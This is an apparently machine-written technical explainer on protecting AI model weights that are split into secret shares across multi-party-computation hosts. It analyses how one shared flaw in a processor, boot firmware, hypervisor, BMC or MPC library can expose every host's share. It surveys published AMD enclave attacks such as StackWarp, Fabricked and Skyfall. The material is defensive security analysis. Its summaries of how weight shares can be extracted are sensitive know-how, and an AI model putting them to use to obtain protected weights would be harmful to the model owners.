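# Common-mode compromise of share holders through shared hardware, firmware and software

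## What share holders are and how one flaw can defeat them all

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An owner who wants to run a valuable model on other organisations' servers, without leaving a complete copy with any of them, can split the weights into shares. Each share looks random, and too few shares together reveal nothing about the weights. The owner gives each share to a different host, or share holder, meaning an organisation's servers that hold the share and compute on it. The hosts run the model together through secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute on data that none of them sees whole.

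Splitting the weights into shares held on different hosts protects them as long as an attacker cannot get into enough of the hosts. Hosts in different countries, with different owners, may still use the same processor, remote-management chip and MPC software, and one flaw in any of these can let an attacker into all the hosts. Common-mode compromise is the compromise of several hosts through a shared cause.

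### Splitting one weight

To keep the numbers small, suppose a weight is a whole number from 0 to 255 and all arithmetic is modulo 256, so counting wraps round to 0 after 255. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, work through the case where the secret is 5. Whoever splits the secret draws a random number, say 201, and gives it to the first host. The second host receives 5 − 201, which is 60 modulo 256. Adding the shares gives 261, which is 5 modulo 256.

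Neither host can narrow down the weight from its own share. The first share is drawn uniformly at random. The second is the weight minus a uniformly random number, so it is uniformly random too, whatever the weight. For the host that holds 201, the weight is 5 if the other share is 60, and 251, which stands for −5 in this notation, if the other share is 50. Every possible weight matches exactly one value of the missing share, and 201 does not make any weight more likely than another. A faster computer does not help, because one share alone contains no information about the weight.

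Working systems do the same modulo 2^64 (about 18 billion billion), which suits 64-bit processors because their arithmetic already wraps around at that value. A fractional weight is first converted to a whole number. With 16 binary places, for example, 1.5 becomes 1.5 × 2^16 = 98,304. Any rounding happens at this step, and the two shares together reproduce the encoded weight exactly. Each share is as long as the encoded weight, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 gigabytes at every host. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that schemes with shorter shares exist. The secrecy of those schemes depends on limits to the attacker's computing power.

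### Running a model on shares

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds. Addition is local, meaning that the hosts exchange no messages. Each host adds the shares it has, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying by a public number is also local. For example, to turn the secret 5, held as the shares 201 and 60, into 3 × 5 + 2, the first host computes 3 × 201 + 2 = 93 (modulo 256) and the second computes 3 × 60 = 180. These new shares sum to 17 (modulo 256).

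Multiplying two secrets, such as a hidden weight and a hidden input, is harder, because the product contains cross terms for which neither host has both factors. The usual remedy is a Beaver triple: shares of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*, prepared in advance. For a weight *x* and an input *y*, the hosts reveal to each other only *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are. They then compute shares of

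*xy* = *c* + *d*·*b* + *e*·*a* + *d*·*e*.

With *x* = 5, *y* = 3, *a* = 100 and *b* = 50, the product *c* is 136 modulo 256, and the hosts reveal 161 and 209. The four terms sum to 136 + 114 + 164 + 113 = 527, which is 15 modulo 256. Each multiplication takes a round of messages and uses up a fresh triple. Comparisons, which networks need for steps such as setting negative values to zero, take three rounds each in the system of Pentyala and colleagues, though many comparisons can share the same rounds.

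This overhead explains why much of the fastest work hides the user's input but leaves the weights public, so anyone planning to protect weights should first check whether a system hides them. Pentyala and colleagues won a 2026 competition for two-server inference on graphics processors (GPUs) at under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but only the candidate drug had to be secret. Their code also accepts secret weights, but hiding the drug, the protein and the weights increases the data each server sends per prediction from about half a megabyte to 41.5 megabytes. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. A 64-token input to the larger model takes about 11 seconds and requires 160 gigabytes of random material prepared in advance. *FuseFSS* also treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) secret-shares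 both the weights and the input, but for much smaller models of the BERT family.

| System | Hidden from each server | Weights | Machines in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentyala and colleagues | Candidate drug | Public; secret weights possible at higher cost | Two workstations with H100 GPUs; in the team's own tests, two processes on one workstation |
| Ma and colleagues | User's prompt | Public unless stated otherwise | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPU per party, EPYC 9654 processors, CUDA 13.0 |
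| Zhang and colleagues | User's input and the weights | Secret-shared | Two local servers, each with an NVIDIA 3090 GPU |

The difference affects security as well as speed. A prompt passes through the hosts once, but shares of the weights may stay on the same machines for months, giving an attacker that long to collect them.

### How many shares an attacker needs

In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to rebuild the secret, and *k* is called the threshold. The example above is 2-of-2. Adding a third host makes it 3-of-3, with two random shares and a third chosen so that the total equals the secret.

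A 2-of-3 scheme uses a straight line to let any two of three hosts rebuild the secret. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, explain the general method with a 3-of-5 example modulo 11, in which the secret 6 is the value of the curve 6 + 9*x* + 8*x*² at *x* = 0. Dropping the last term leaves the line 6 + 9*x* and gives a 2-of-3 scheme. The three hosts receive the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 4, 2 and 0 modulo 11. Any two of these points determine the line, and so the secret. One point is not enough, because every possible secret has a line that passes through it.

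The third host in a 2-of-3 scheme lets it tolerate the outage of one host. It doesn't add secrecy, because an attacker still needs only two shares and can now get them from any of three pairs of hosts. A flaw common to just two of the three hosts is enough to break 2-of-3, but not 3-of-3.

Threshold notation varies between documents. NIST often writes *f*-out-of-*n*, where *f* is the number of compromised components that the scheme tolerates, so a scheme with *f* = 2 and *n* = 3 needs all three shares. The protocol that computes on the shares can also tolerate fewer corrupted servers than the total number of servers suggests. Pentyala and colleagues mention several three-server systems (ABY3, SecureNN and Falcon) that make comparisons more efficient by assuming an honest majority, an assumption that fails if two servers are corrupted.

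### What the proofs take as given

Cryptographers distinguish attackers by what the corrupted hosts do. A passive, or semi-honest, host follows the protocol, but the attacker studies its share and the messages it receives. An active, or malicious, host may deviate in any way, for instance by sending false values to see how the others respond. Protection against active hosts needs further checks, which add overhead, and the three systems in the table all assume semi-honest servers. This protection is weaker than a buyer may think, because an intruder who can run code on a host can make it deviate, so a proof for semi-honest servers does not necessarily cover even one thoroughly hacked machine. Defences against deviation, for their part, do not help once an attacker can quietly read *k* shares out of memory.

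All such proofs depend on a limit to the number of corrupt parties. Ma and colleagues assume that at most one of two parties is corrupt, and show that this party's view could be simulated from what it is already entitled to know. The theorem does not apply if both are corrupt, and it contains no estimate of how likely that is or explanation of why a host would remain uncorrupted. The condition is usually written as "non-colluding servers", which in full means that no single party controls or reads *k* shares, whether by agreement among the hosts or by attack.

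Many systems also rely on a dealer, another party that prepares the random triples and masks. Pentyala and colleagues trust the dealer not to collude with either server. The dealer never sees an input, but it knows *a*, and each server sees *x* − *a*. An attacker with the dealer's records and one server's messages can add *a* to *x* − *a* to get *x*, which is the weight if the weights are the secret. A count of hosts should therefore include the dealer, unless the protocol has the two servers generate this material themselves, which takes more preparation work.

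Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, observe that many academic papers "simply assume" non-colluding servers, whereas the guarantee holds only if there is no central point of attack. In their first example, a developer rents virtual machines from several cloud providers but keeps the administrator's credentials for all of them, so anyone who steals those credentials obtains every share. Some deployments have separate operators. For Firefox's usage statistics, Firefox runs one server and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group runs the other. The two organisations had to test and debug together without a common release process, and such difficulties give hosts a reason to standardise on the same software.

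Research set-ups are even more uniform. The tests for *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) used eleven Alibaba Cloud servers, all with 32-core AMD EPYC processors, to represent between 11 and 63 parties. Identical machines make sense for measuring speed, and their use in tests is no evidence of how anyone would deploy the protocol. But a builder who copies the published configuration also copies its common parts.

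### One cause, several hosts

Common-mode compromise and collusion both give an attacker *k* shares. Collusion requires hosts to agree to cheat, and contracts, audits, legal penalties and the choice of rival organisations as hosts all make that less likely. A common-mode compromise can happen without any host knowing, even if every host is honest and careful, and a contract does nothing to prevent one that exploits a processor flaw.

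In their NIST report, Brandão and colleagues list three ways compromise can spread across the parts of a threshold scheme: common, independent and sequential. If an attacker has one chance in a hundred of compromising each of two hosts, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting both shares is one in ten thousand. If a single flaw accounts for the whole chance at both hosts, the chance of getting both shares is still one in a hundred, and the second host adds no protection. When hosts are compromised one after another, defenders have time to replace all the shares with new random ones before the attacker has enough, but they don't have that time if a flaw opens every host in the same hour. For such reasons, Brandão and colleagues warn in the NIST bulletin that a threshold alone does not make a system safer than an ordinary one; more components also mean more places to attack.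 A scheme can also replace the threshold with a list of the sets of hosts that may be compromised together. The colour corruption model is one way to write such a list, and it gives hosts with a common weakness the same colour.

The common cause can sit anywhere in a host's stack, which is everything its computation depends on:

- The processor executes the software and works on shares in unencrypted form. Its memory encryption, where present, protects data only outside the chip.
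- The accelerator, such as a GPU, does the bulk of the model's arithmetic and has memory and firmware of its own. Firmware is software stored in a device that starts or controls it beneath the operating system.
- Boot firmware starts the server and loads what comes next, so malicious code here can alter the later layers.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board through which staff administer the server remotely, even when it is switched off.
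- The hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart. Customers of one cloud provider often depend on the same one.
- The operating system and its drivers control which programs can reach memory, disks and accelerators.
- An enclave is a hardware-protected environment, here including confidential virtual machines, meant to hide data from the server's own operator. Attestation is a signed hardware report of which software a machine is running.
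- The MPC library carries out the protocol, and a random number generator supplies its masks. A flaw in the protocol or predictable random numbers can expose the secret while every server works as designed.
- Update channels and administrators' accounts can change many of the other layers. They are also a route for an implant, malicious hardware or code that someone inserts before or during delivery or update.

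Hosts that differ in eight of these layers but match in the ninth can still be compromised together if the ninth gives access to the share. A safeguard can itself be the common part, as with enclaves. Dauterman and colleagues propose that users check, through attestation, that every host runs the same published code. This check exposes a host that has swapped the code, but it also means that any bug in the code is present on every host. The researchers acknowledge that protecting against a shared bug would take different implementations or formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that the code is correct. They also recommend using different kinds of enclave hardware, but note that there are few vendors, so a system with many hosts will have to repeat some.

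### Three kinds of loss

A compromised host can threaten the secrecy of the weights, the correctness of the model's output or the availability of the service, and a scheme can protect the first well but the others poorly. Brandão and colleagues calculate that 3-of-3 sharing of a signing key keeps the key secret even if two of the three parties are compromised. However, a single party can halt the service by not responding, or spoil the result by returning a false value unless someone checks it. A signature is easy to check, but there is usually no equally quick test for a language model's answer, so correct output depends more heavily on the protocol's own defences. A 2-of-3 scheme keeps the secret if only one host is compromised, rather than two, but can keep running when one host is down if the protocol allows it.

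Shared flaws can cause all three losses. For example, a faulty update that crashes every host at once is a common-mode failure. Secrecy is the main concern here because its loss is hard to notice and impossible to reverse. Operators can restart a service or recompute a wrong answer, but issuing new shares does not remove a copy of the weights that an attacker has already reconstructed.

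## Listing what the hosts have in common

Papers on multi-server systems usually defend the non-collusion assumption by describing who the hosts are. *P²RAG* (2026), a two-server system for searching a private document collection, borrows a Microsoft paper's argument that law, cost or rival business interests may prevent the hosts from colluding, and that independent attackers who break into different systems may be unable to coordinate. The second part assumes that there are several attackers and that the systems are different, but a single attacker could compromise both servers through a flaw they share. To find out whether the systems are different, an assessor has to list what each host runs and compare the lists.

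### Recording every component

*A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) describes INDaaS, a tool that lists what servers have in common in cloud services whose backup systems should not all fail at once. Programs on each server record its network route to the outside, including each switch along the way, the model number of each hardware part, and the packages each application uses. They write everything in one format so that an auditor can compare servers.

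For share holders the entries need more detail, because it matters who wrote a component and who can replace it. An entry for boot firmware from AMI, a company that supplies firmware to many server makers, might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | AMI Aptio V, with its release number |
| Origin of the code | AMI's own code and the open-source project EDK II |
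| Optional parts | Network boot included but switched off |
| Who can replace it | The board maker signs updates; the host's staff install them |
| How an attacker reaches it | From the server itself, with administrator's rights |
| What control of it gives | Everything that loads later, including the share |

The list should include every machine that handles a share or the material that masks it, with a separate column for the dealer if there is one. Backup servers belong on it too, as do monitoring agents, which are easy to forget. In an Amazon outage that Zhai describes, a bug in a data collection agent on one storage server disabled services across several supposedly separate zones. An agent with administrator's rights can also read memory, so an attacker could use it to obtain the share.

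Two lists can only be matched if they use the same name for the same thing. Zhai identifies a software package by its standard name and version number, which is too narrow for security. A flaw often persists through many versions, so one exploit may work on two hosts with different versions of a library. It is safer to match on the name and use the version only to check whether a known flaw applies. In its reactor risk models, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) matches more broadly, grouping components that could easily fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A server inventory should also record who maintains each host, since two hosts with quite different machines may employ the same contractor.

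### Four kinds of sharing

Sharing is easiest to find when hosts use an identical product. A purchasing record is enough to show that two hosts have the same GPU model and driver.

Code with a common ancestor is harder to see because it appears under different brands. Boot firmware is a well-documented case. Many suppliers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source reference version of UEFI, the standard for boot firmware. *PixieFail*, a report by the security company Quarkslab, describes nine vulnerabilities in the part of EDK II that starts a computer over a network. Quarkslab found them in what it calls a "cursory inspection". SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, Arm, Insyde, Phoenix and AMI all use the module. A buyer who chose AMI firmware for one host and Insyde for another would have the same flaws in both.

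Branches of the same code can also differ in which fixes they contain. CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025) describes flaws that AMI, the original supplier, said it had already dealt with, but that resurfaced in firmware from the board maker Gigabyte. An inventory should therefore record which fixes each branch has taken, as well as where the code came from. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, publishes each vendor's status when it knows it.

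Different vendors can make the same design choice without sharing any code. Dauterman and colleagues point out that enclaves generally do not hide memory access patterns, meaning which addresses a program reads and writes. If those addresses depend on secret data, the program can leak that data on either of two vendors' enclaves, so buying from both does not help. Sometimes it is unclear whether vendors copied code or made the same mistake separately. SecurityWeek reported that ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI had all confirmed a fault in some of their motherboards, in the mechanism that should prevent attached devices from tampering with memory. For the inventory, the presence of such a fault at several hosts matters more than its origin. To find this kind of sharing, an assessor has to compare how components work, because their names and suppliers will not match.

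A shared signing key or update channel can expose hosts to the same attack even if they have no flawed program in common. With Secure Boot, firmware starts only programs that carry a signature it trusts, and firmware from many makers trusts Microsoft's. CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes exploitable flaws in old, Microsoft-signed versions of shim, a small boot program. An attacker can bring such a version to a machine that has never used it, and the machine will accept the signature. A list of installed software would not include the program. Microsoft's remedy is a revocation list of forbidden signatures, which protects only the machines that have received the latest version. Sarvepalli, in a CERT/CC note on a different signed tool, urges cloud providers to confirm that their machines enforce the revocation, particularly in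 virtualised environments. The inventory should therefore include the keys that each host trusts and the date of its revocation list. It should also include each host's update channels, because whoever controls a vendor's update service can send code to every host that installs its updates.

### Grading by reach

Each shared item should be graded by how an attacker could exploit it. The most serious are those an attacker can exploit remotely, with a single attack that works on every host. Next are flaws that only someone who already controls the server can use. Flaws that require physical access come last, since an attacker must visit each site or have help there.

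Broadnax, Koch and colleagues, in *Fortified Multi-Party Computation*, give a reason to put remote attacks first. In their example, government agencies from two countries want to compare their wanted lists. Both can plausibly keep strangers away from their machines, but may still be open to remote attack by a third state.

The grade depends on the host's set-up as well as on the flaw. Most of the PixieFail vulnerabilities require the attacker to be on the same local network, though Quarkslab says some attacks are possible from other networks. If two hosts boot their servers over separate, closed networks, an attacker would first have to get into each one. If those networks were linked for joint administration, getting into one would be enough.

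A severity score is a poor substitute for the grade. AMI's *Security Audit Reported Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a flaw in Aptio V a score of 8.7 out of 10, but the accompanying code shows that the attacker needs local access and high privileges. The score is high because the damage would be severe. On an ordinary server, such a flaw adds little immediate danger, since someone with full control can already read the share from memory. It matters more where an enclave is meant to hide the share from the administrator, or where altered firmware would survive reinstalling the operating system. In either case, the attacker still needs a way into each host, so an assessor should list the flaw together with the possible ways in.

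The fault in motherboards from ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI belongs to the physical grade, because the attacker has to plug a malicious device into the computer. Distance between sites helps against this kind of attack, but not against remote attacks or attacks by a host's own technicians, who have physical access every day.

A flaw in code that several hosts share may not expose all of them to compromise. Many makers' firmware includes the UEFI Shell, a set of diagnostic commands that run before the operating system. CERT/CC explains that some of these commands can display or change physical memory. When researchers disclosed a flaw connected with the shell, AMI confirmed that it was affected. Insyde's firmware has the same ancestor code as AMI's, from TianoCore, the project behind EDK II. Insyde told CERT/CC that the problem came from this common code, but that most devices with its firmware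 were probably safe because they did not include the shell in the relevant place.

For each host, an assessor must check whether the flawed part is present and switched on, whether an attacker can reach it, and whether control of it leads to the share. Vendors don't always give reasons for their answers. In a 2026 CERT/CC note on signed boot programs, AMI explains that its released source does not include the certificates, whereas Insyde is listed as "Not Affected" without explanation. Even a well-supported answer rules out only that flaw. A host unaffected by PixieFail may still be affected by the next flaw found in EDK II if it runs other EDK II code, so EDK II stays on the host's list.

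### The colour corruption model

MPC proofs usually limit only the number of corrupt parties. *FortifiedIPS* (Vogl, 2021), a master's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, mathematically models the attacker's need for an exploit. In its model, each party consists of several devices with different hardware, operating systems and software, and each device has a colour.

The attacker can corrupt machines in two ways. It can take over a party and all its devices, which represents physical access and matches the usual kind of corruption in MPC proofs. It can also learn the colour of each device, choose one colour, and take over any device of that colour in any party, which represents a remote exploit. The attacker can take over these devices at different times, depending on how the protocol unfolds.

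The model works only if devices of different colours have nothing in common. Vogl writes that if they share a single exploitable component, all the additional benefit is lost. The ordinary security of the protocol remains, but a party that has lost some of its devices then counts as entirely corrupt. Vogl thinks three to five colours are realistic. There are few hardware manufacturers and even fewer operating system kernels, and writing several independent implementations of a protocol is expensive.

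Vogl then builds a protocol for this setting in which the parties jointly simulate many servers and check samples of one another's work. Each device handles an equal part of its party's simulation. A party can lose up to a quarter of its devices and still take part as an honest party, with its input and output secret. It needs at least four devices to survive the loss of one colour, or five if the underlying protocol fails as soon as a full quarter of the simulated servers are corrupt. Surviving the loss of two colours would take at least eight, which Vogl considers unreasonable.

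The protection requires many more simulated servers. For two parties with five devices each, Vogl calculates that the protocol needs roughly 6,000 to 8,000 to keep the chance of successful cheating at about one in a trillion. The original protocol, with one device per party, needs 1,500 to 2,000. With four devices per party, the number is more than twice as high as with five.

Vogl proves security against an attacker who must choose which whole parties to corrupt before the protocol starts but can take over devices of the chosen colour at any time. Security against an attacker who can also choose whole parties during the protocol is a conjecture. The proof assumes that the attacker compromises devices of only one colour and that a party's devices can trust one another during the initial set-up. It also assumes that no remote attacker can corrupt the machine that splits the party's input and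 reassembles its output. Vogl suggests disconnecting this machine from outside networks whenever it holds complete data. That would suit an owner who loads a model's weights once, but a service that answers users all day would have to disconnect the machine for every answer or send the answers out in shares.

A proof cannot settle whether only one colour will be compromised, because that depends on the real machines. Vogl's arrangement also differs from a typical plan for protecting weights, because its colours separate the devices inside each party. Three hosts with five devices each would need fifteen machines, and every site would have to maintain five different stacks. Most builders will have one stack per host, but they can still apply the idea of colours between hosts.

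### Three hosts compared

Suppose three hosts have the following components. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux, OpenBMC is open-source firmware for management controllers, and L is an MPC library.

| Layer | Host A | Host B | Host C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Nvidia | Nvidia | Another maker |
| Processor | Intel | AMD | AMD |
| BMC firmware | AMI | AMI | OpenBMC |
| Hypervisor | KVM | KVM | Another hypervisor |
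| MPC library | L | L | L |

We assume for now that controlling any component of a host gives an attacker that host's share. A cut set is a set of components whose compromise yields at least *k* shares, but would yield fewer if any component were left out. Zhai calls the equivalent for outages a minimal risk group and finds it with a diagram of logic gates. Each host has an OR gate, because any one of its components is enough. The hosts' gates feed into an AND gate if the attacker needs all the hosts, or a 2-of-3 gate if two of three are enough.

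Zhai's diagrams need one change when the concern is secrecy. In a study of outages, two redundant servers inside a host go under an AND gate, because the service stops only if both fail. In a study of secrecy, they go under an OR gate if both have a copy of the share. An attacker then needs to compromise only one of them, so adding a spare server to prevent outages makes theft more likely.

Under 3-of-3 sharing, L is the only one-component cut set, because no other component is present at all three hosts. Under 2-of-3 sharing, there are five. Nvidia, AMI and KVM each expose the shares at A and B, AMD exposes those at B and C, and L exposes all three. Intel and the three components unique to C are not cut sets because each exposes only one share.

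The attacker can also combine two flaws, and under 3-of-3 there are thirteen pairs that suffice. Twelve of them combine Nvidia, AMI or KVM, each of which opens A and B, with any of the four components of C besides L. The thirteenth is Intel with AMD. Under 2-of-3, only three pairs do not already contain a component that is sufficient alone, and these are Intel with any of the three components unique to C. Having fewer such pairs does not make 2-of-3 safer, because so many single flaws are already enough. Zhai ranks cut sets from smallest to largest, which is a sensible order for inspection when nobody has estimated how likely each flaw is.

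Listing the components separately avoids overstating what the hosts share, as colours alone would. Vogl gives two devices the same colour if any of their components overlap. Even if each host had its own version of L, A and B would match through Nvidia, and B and C through AMD. All three would then have the same colour, although no single component would give an attacker access to all three.

The table has no row for boot firmware. Suppose that A's comes from AMI, B's from Insyde and C's from Phoenix. All three derive from EDK II, so a row that records the code's origin adds EDK II to both lists of one-component cut sets, while a row that records only the brand adds nothing. With EDK II included, the 3-of-3 list grows from one entry to two, and the 2-of-3 list from five to six. If C's firmware leaves out the network boot module, a flaw in that module lets an attacker compromise only A and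 B, which is no longer enough under 3-of-3. EDK II stays on the 3-of-3 list as long as C runs other parts of it.

An assessor can easily find these single components, even in a large deployment, by counting the hosts at which each component appears. Finding every larger cut set is much harder, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the diagram. Zhai's faster method marks components as failed at random, checks whether the whole system fails, and repeats this many times. On a model of a cloud with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, it identified about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours. Missing 10% may be tolerable in a study of outages but is more serious here, because an attacker needs only one of the missed cut sets.

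### What does not appear in the inventory

A host's operator can list only the components they know about. heise online's *UEFI BIOS flaws* notes that boot firmware consists of many components, often from several vendors, and a buyer usually sees only the name on the finished product. Vendors may also need time to find out whether a flaw affects their products. iTnews' *Ubiquitous UEFI implementation has serious vulnerabilities* reported that the PixieFail vulnerabilities affected AMI, Insyde, Intel and Phoenix but not Toshiba, and that another 18 vendors, including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Cisco, were still investigating.

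A software bill of materials, a supplier's list of the components in a product, can fill part of this gap. It could show, for example, that three brands of boot firmware all contain EDK II. But it includes only the components that the supplier knows about and declares, and the buyer cannot tell from a component's name whether the risky module is switched on or whether the supplier has added a fix to an old version.

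A firmware measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, that the server records as it starts. If it matches the vendor's published value, the host is running the declared version. Different measurements at two hosts are almost no evidence about whether their code has a common origin, because changing one character changes the whole hash. AMI and Insyde firmware would have different measurements even if both contained the same flawed module. An assessor therefore needs the bill of materials to trace the code's origins and the measurement to check that the host is running the firmware the bill describes.

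Hosts may also be unwilling to show their inventories to one another, since a complete inventory is useful to an attacker. In Zhai's private comparison, each host encrypts its list of components and passes it round the group, and every other host adds a layer of encryption. Identical entries still match at the end, so the hosts can count them without revealing the components' names. Zhai measures similarity as the number of components common to all hosts divided by the number of different components across them.

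That measure suits a customer choosing between cloud providers better than someone protecting weights. If three hosts have 500 components each and only the MPC library in common, the similarity is 1 in 1,498. The hosts look almost independent, but a flaw in that library may compromise all three. The count of common components is more useful, and under a 2-of-3 scheme each pair of hosts needs its own count. If a count is above zero, someone trusted has to see the components' names to judge how serious the overlap is.

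Private comparison also depends on hosts listing their components honestly, because a host that leaves some out will appear more independent than it is. Zhai suggests that hosts sign and keep the data they submit, so that an authorised inspector can check it later. Zhai's software collector records installed packages but not how running services depend on one another. Two hosts with different packages may both rely on the same outside service to store their encryption keys, so that service needs its own entry.

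Even a complete inventory goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that a check before deployment, such as INDaaS, cannot detect common causes that arrive with later updates, and proposes a new check at every important change to the system. For share holders, such changes include a new hypervisor, a replacement server board or a new maintenance contractor at any one host, because each can give that host something in common with another, unchanged host.

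## Checking processors, accelerators and their memory encryption

Every host relies on its processor to run software correctly, to keep programs and virtual machines apart, and to supply random numbers for the protocol's masks. A host that uses enclaves also relies on the processor to hide the share from the server's operators. Nearly all the processor attacks that researchers published between late 2025 and the end of 2026 defeat only this last protection, so an assessor should first establish which hosts depend on it.

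### Hosts without enclaves

On a host without enclaves, anyone who controls the hypervisor can already read the share, so an attack that requires this control adds no risk. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers behind Mior, an attack on AMD's enclaves, make the same point about ordinary virtual machines.

Such a host is still exposed to flaws that let one program read another's data without special privileges. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three such flaws in AMD's Turin server processors. Customers had to patch the operating system in their virtual machines, then stop and restart them. Using a different brand of processor may not help. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes Branch Target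 Reuse, one of a family of attacks that exploit a processor's predictions about which instruction comes next. It targets software that generates machine code as it runs, as web browsers and some programming languages do.

An attacker has to run code on the same machine as the share to exploit flaws like these. A server that runs only the MPC software, with no browser and no other customers, offers few ways to do that. For hosts without enclaves, exclusive use of the server may therefore matter more than the brand of processor.

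### What an enclave adds

The two main server enclaves are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory with keys the hypervisor cannot read and controlling which software can access that memory. Intel also sells an older type, SGX, which protects individual programs.

Enclaves change the cut sets. Suppose the three hosts compared earlier all run the MPC library L inside enclaves, with TDX at host A and SEV-SNP at hosts B and C. Without enclaves, a flaw in the hypervisor KVM was enough under 2-of-3 sharing, because it exposed the shares at A and B. With enclaves, the attacker also needs a flaw in TDX to read A's share and a flaw in SEV-SNP to read B's. Getting the shares at B and C instead also takes three flaws, in KVM, C's hypervisor and SEV-SNP. But if all three hosts used KVM and SEV-SNP, one flaw in each would expose every share, even under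 3-of-3 sharing.

A dishonest operator already controls the hypervisor, so they need only the enclave flaw to compromise the share on that host. A flaw in L remains as dangerous as before, because L works on the share inside the enclave.

Shares can also be lost through forged attestation reports. An owner who relies on enclaves will normally send a share only after checking the report, so an attacker who can forge one may receive the share on a machine with no protection.

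### Flaws in AMD's enclaves

The StackWarp attack, published in January 2026, exploits a processor circuit called the stack engine. A program uses an area of memory called the stack to record such things as where to continue after each function, and a stack pointer marks its current position there. The stack engine tracks changes to the pointer to save time. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that when hyperthreading lets two programs share one processor core, software on one half of the core could switch off the engine for the other half. A malicious hypervisor can do this at a chosen moment to shift a protected machine's stack pointer by up to 640 bytes at once, which changes what the machine's programs do.

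The team recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature. It also bypassed password checks and ran its own code in the virtual machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Code in the kernel can read everything in the machine, including a share.

*StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as affected when hyperthreading is on. The researchers found the underlying fault in all eight chips in their table. Six of those chips, including the only Zen 5 chip, lack the enclave feature that the attack needs, but their paper also reports attacks on fully patched Zen 5 processors. AMD has released a fix in microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Switching off hyperthreading also stops the attack.

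Four more attacks exploit the Infinity Fabric, which links the small chips that make up an AMD server processor and carries their data to memory and attached devices. A security co-processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), sets up SEV-SNP and enforces its rules. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to a change in which components AMD's design trusts. The boot firmware and hypervisor can configure parts of the fabric, which was reasonable when both were trusted on every server. SEV-SNP treats both as possible attackers, but the PSP still relies on the fabric to send its data to the right place.

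The first of the four was Fabricked. When SEV-SNP starts, the PSP fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) found that malicious boot firmware could alter the routes to attached devices, and that these routes took precedence over the routes to memory. This kept the PSP's entries from reaching the table, so the table could not stop the hypervisor from tampering with protected memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time.

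*Mior* (2026) describes an attack that has the same effect but works by sending the PSP's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card because they believe the PSP reads its entries back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. Start-up finished without an error, and all 1,000 attempts worked. Servers that run AI models usually have graphics cards, so the need for such a device is hardly an obstacle there.

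The attack in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) does not need altered boot firmware. The paper explains that the PSP uses its full privileges even for routine memory accesses. A hypervisor can therefore change the routes so that a routine write reaches the processor's own settings, including those that protect enclave memory from attached devices.

Processor cores store recent changes in caches before writing them to memory. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that a hypervisor could use a setting to make the PSP ignore those caches and work from old data.

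Skyfall, published in November 2026, exploits the cache. An AMD processor finds data quickly by comparing short tags computed from addresses, and two addresses can have the same tag. *SKYFALL* describes using such matches to read data that the processor should withhold. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a protected machine fail to start, part of the machine's saved state stays in the cache, and the hypervisor can read it.

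The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key and the contents of registers, the processor's small working stores. They had altered the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could reach that moment by stepping through the machine's instructions. A share may take up 56 gigabytes, and registers hold only a tiny part of it. The disk key matters more, because an attacker who has it and a copy of the encrypted disk can decrypt any share stored there.

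| Attack | What the attacker must control | Processors | What the researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | RSA key; control of the machine's kernel |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | AMD EPYC servers | Protected memory; attestation reports |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5, both tested | Protected memory; attestation reports |
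| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5, both tested | Protected memory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and an attached device | Zen 5 tested; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Protected memory; attestation reports |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC servers | Register contents; disk-encryption key |

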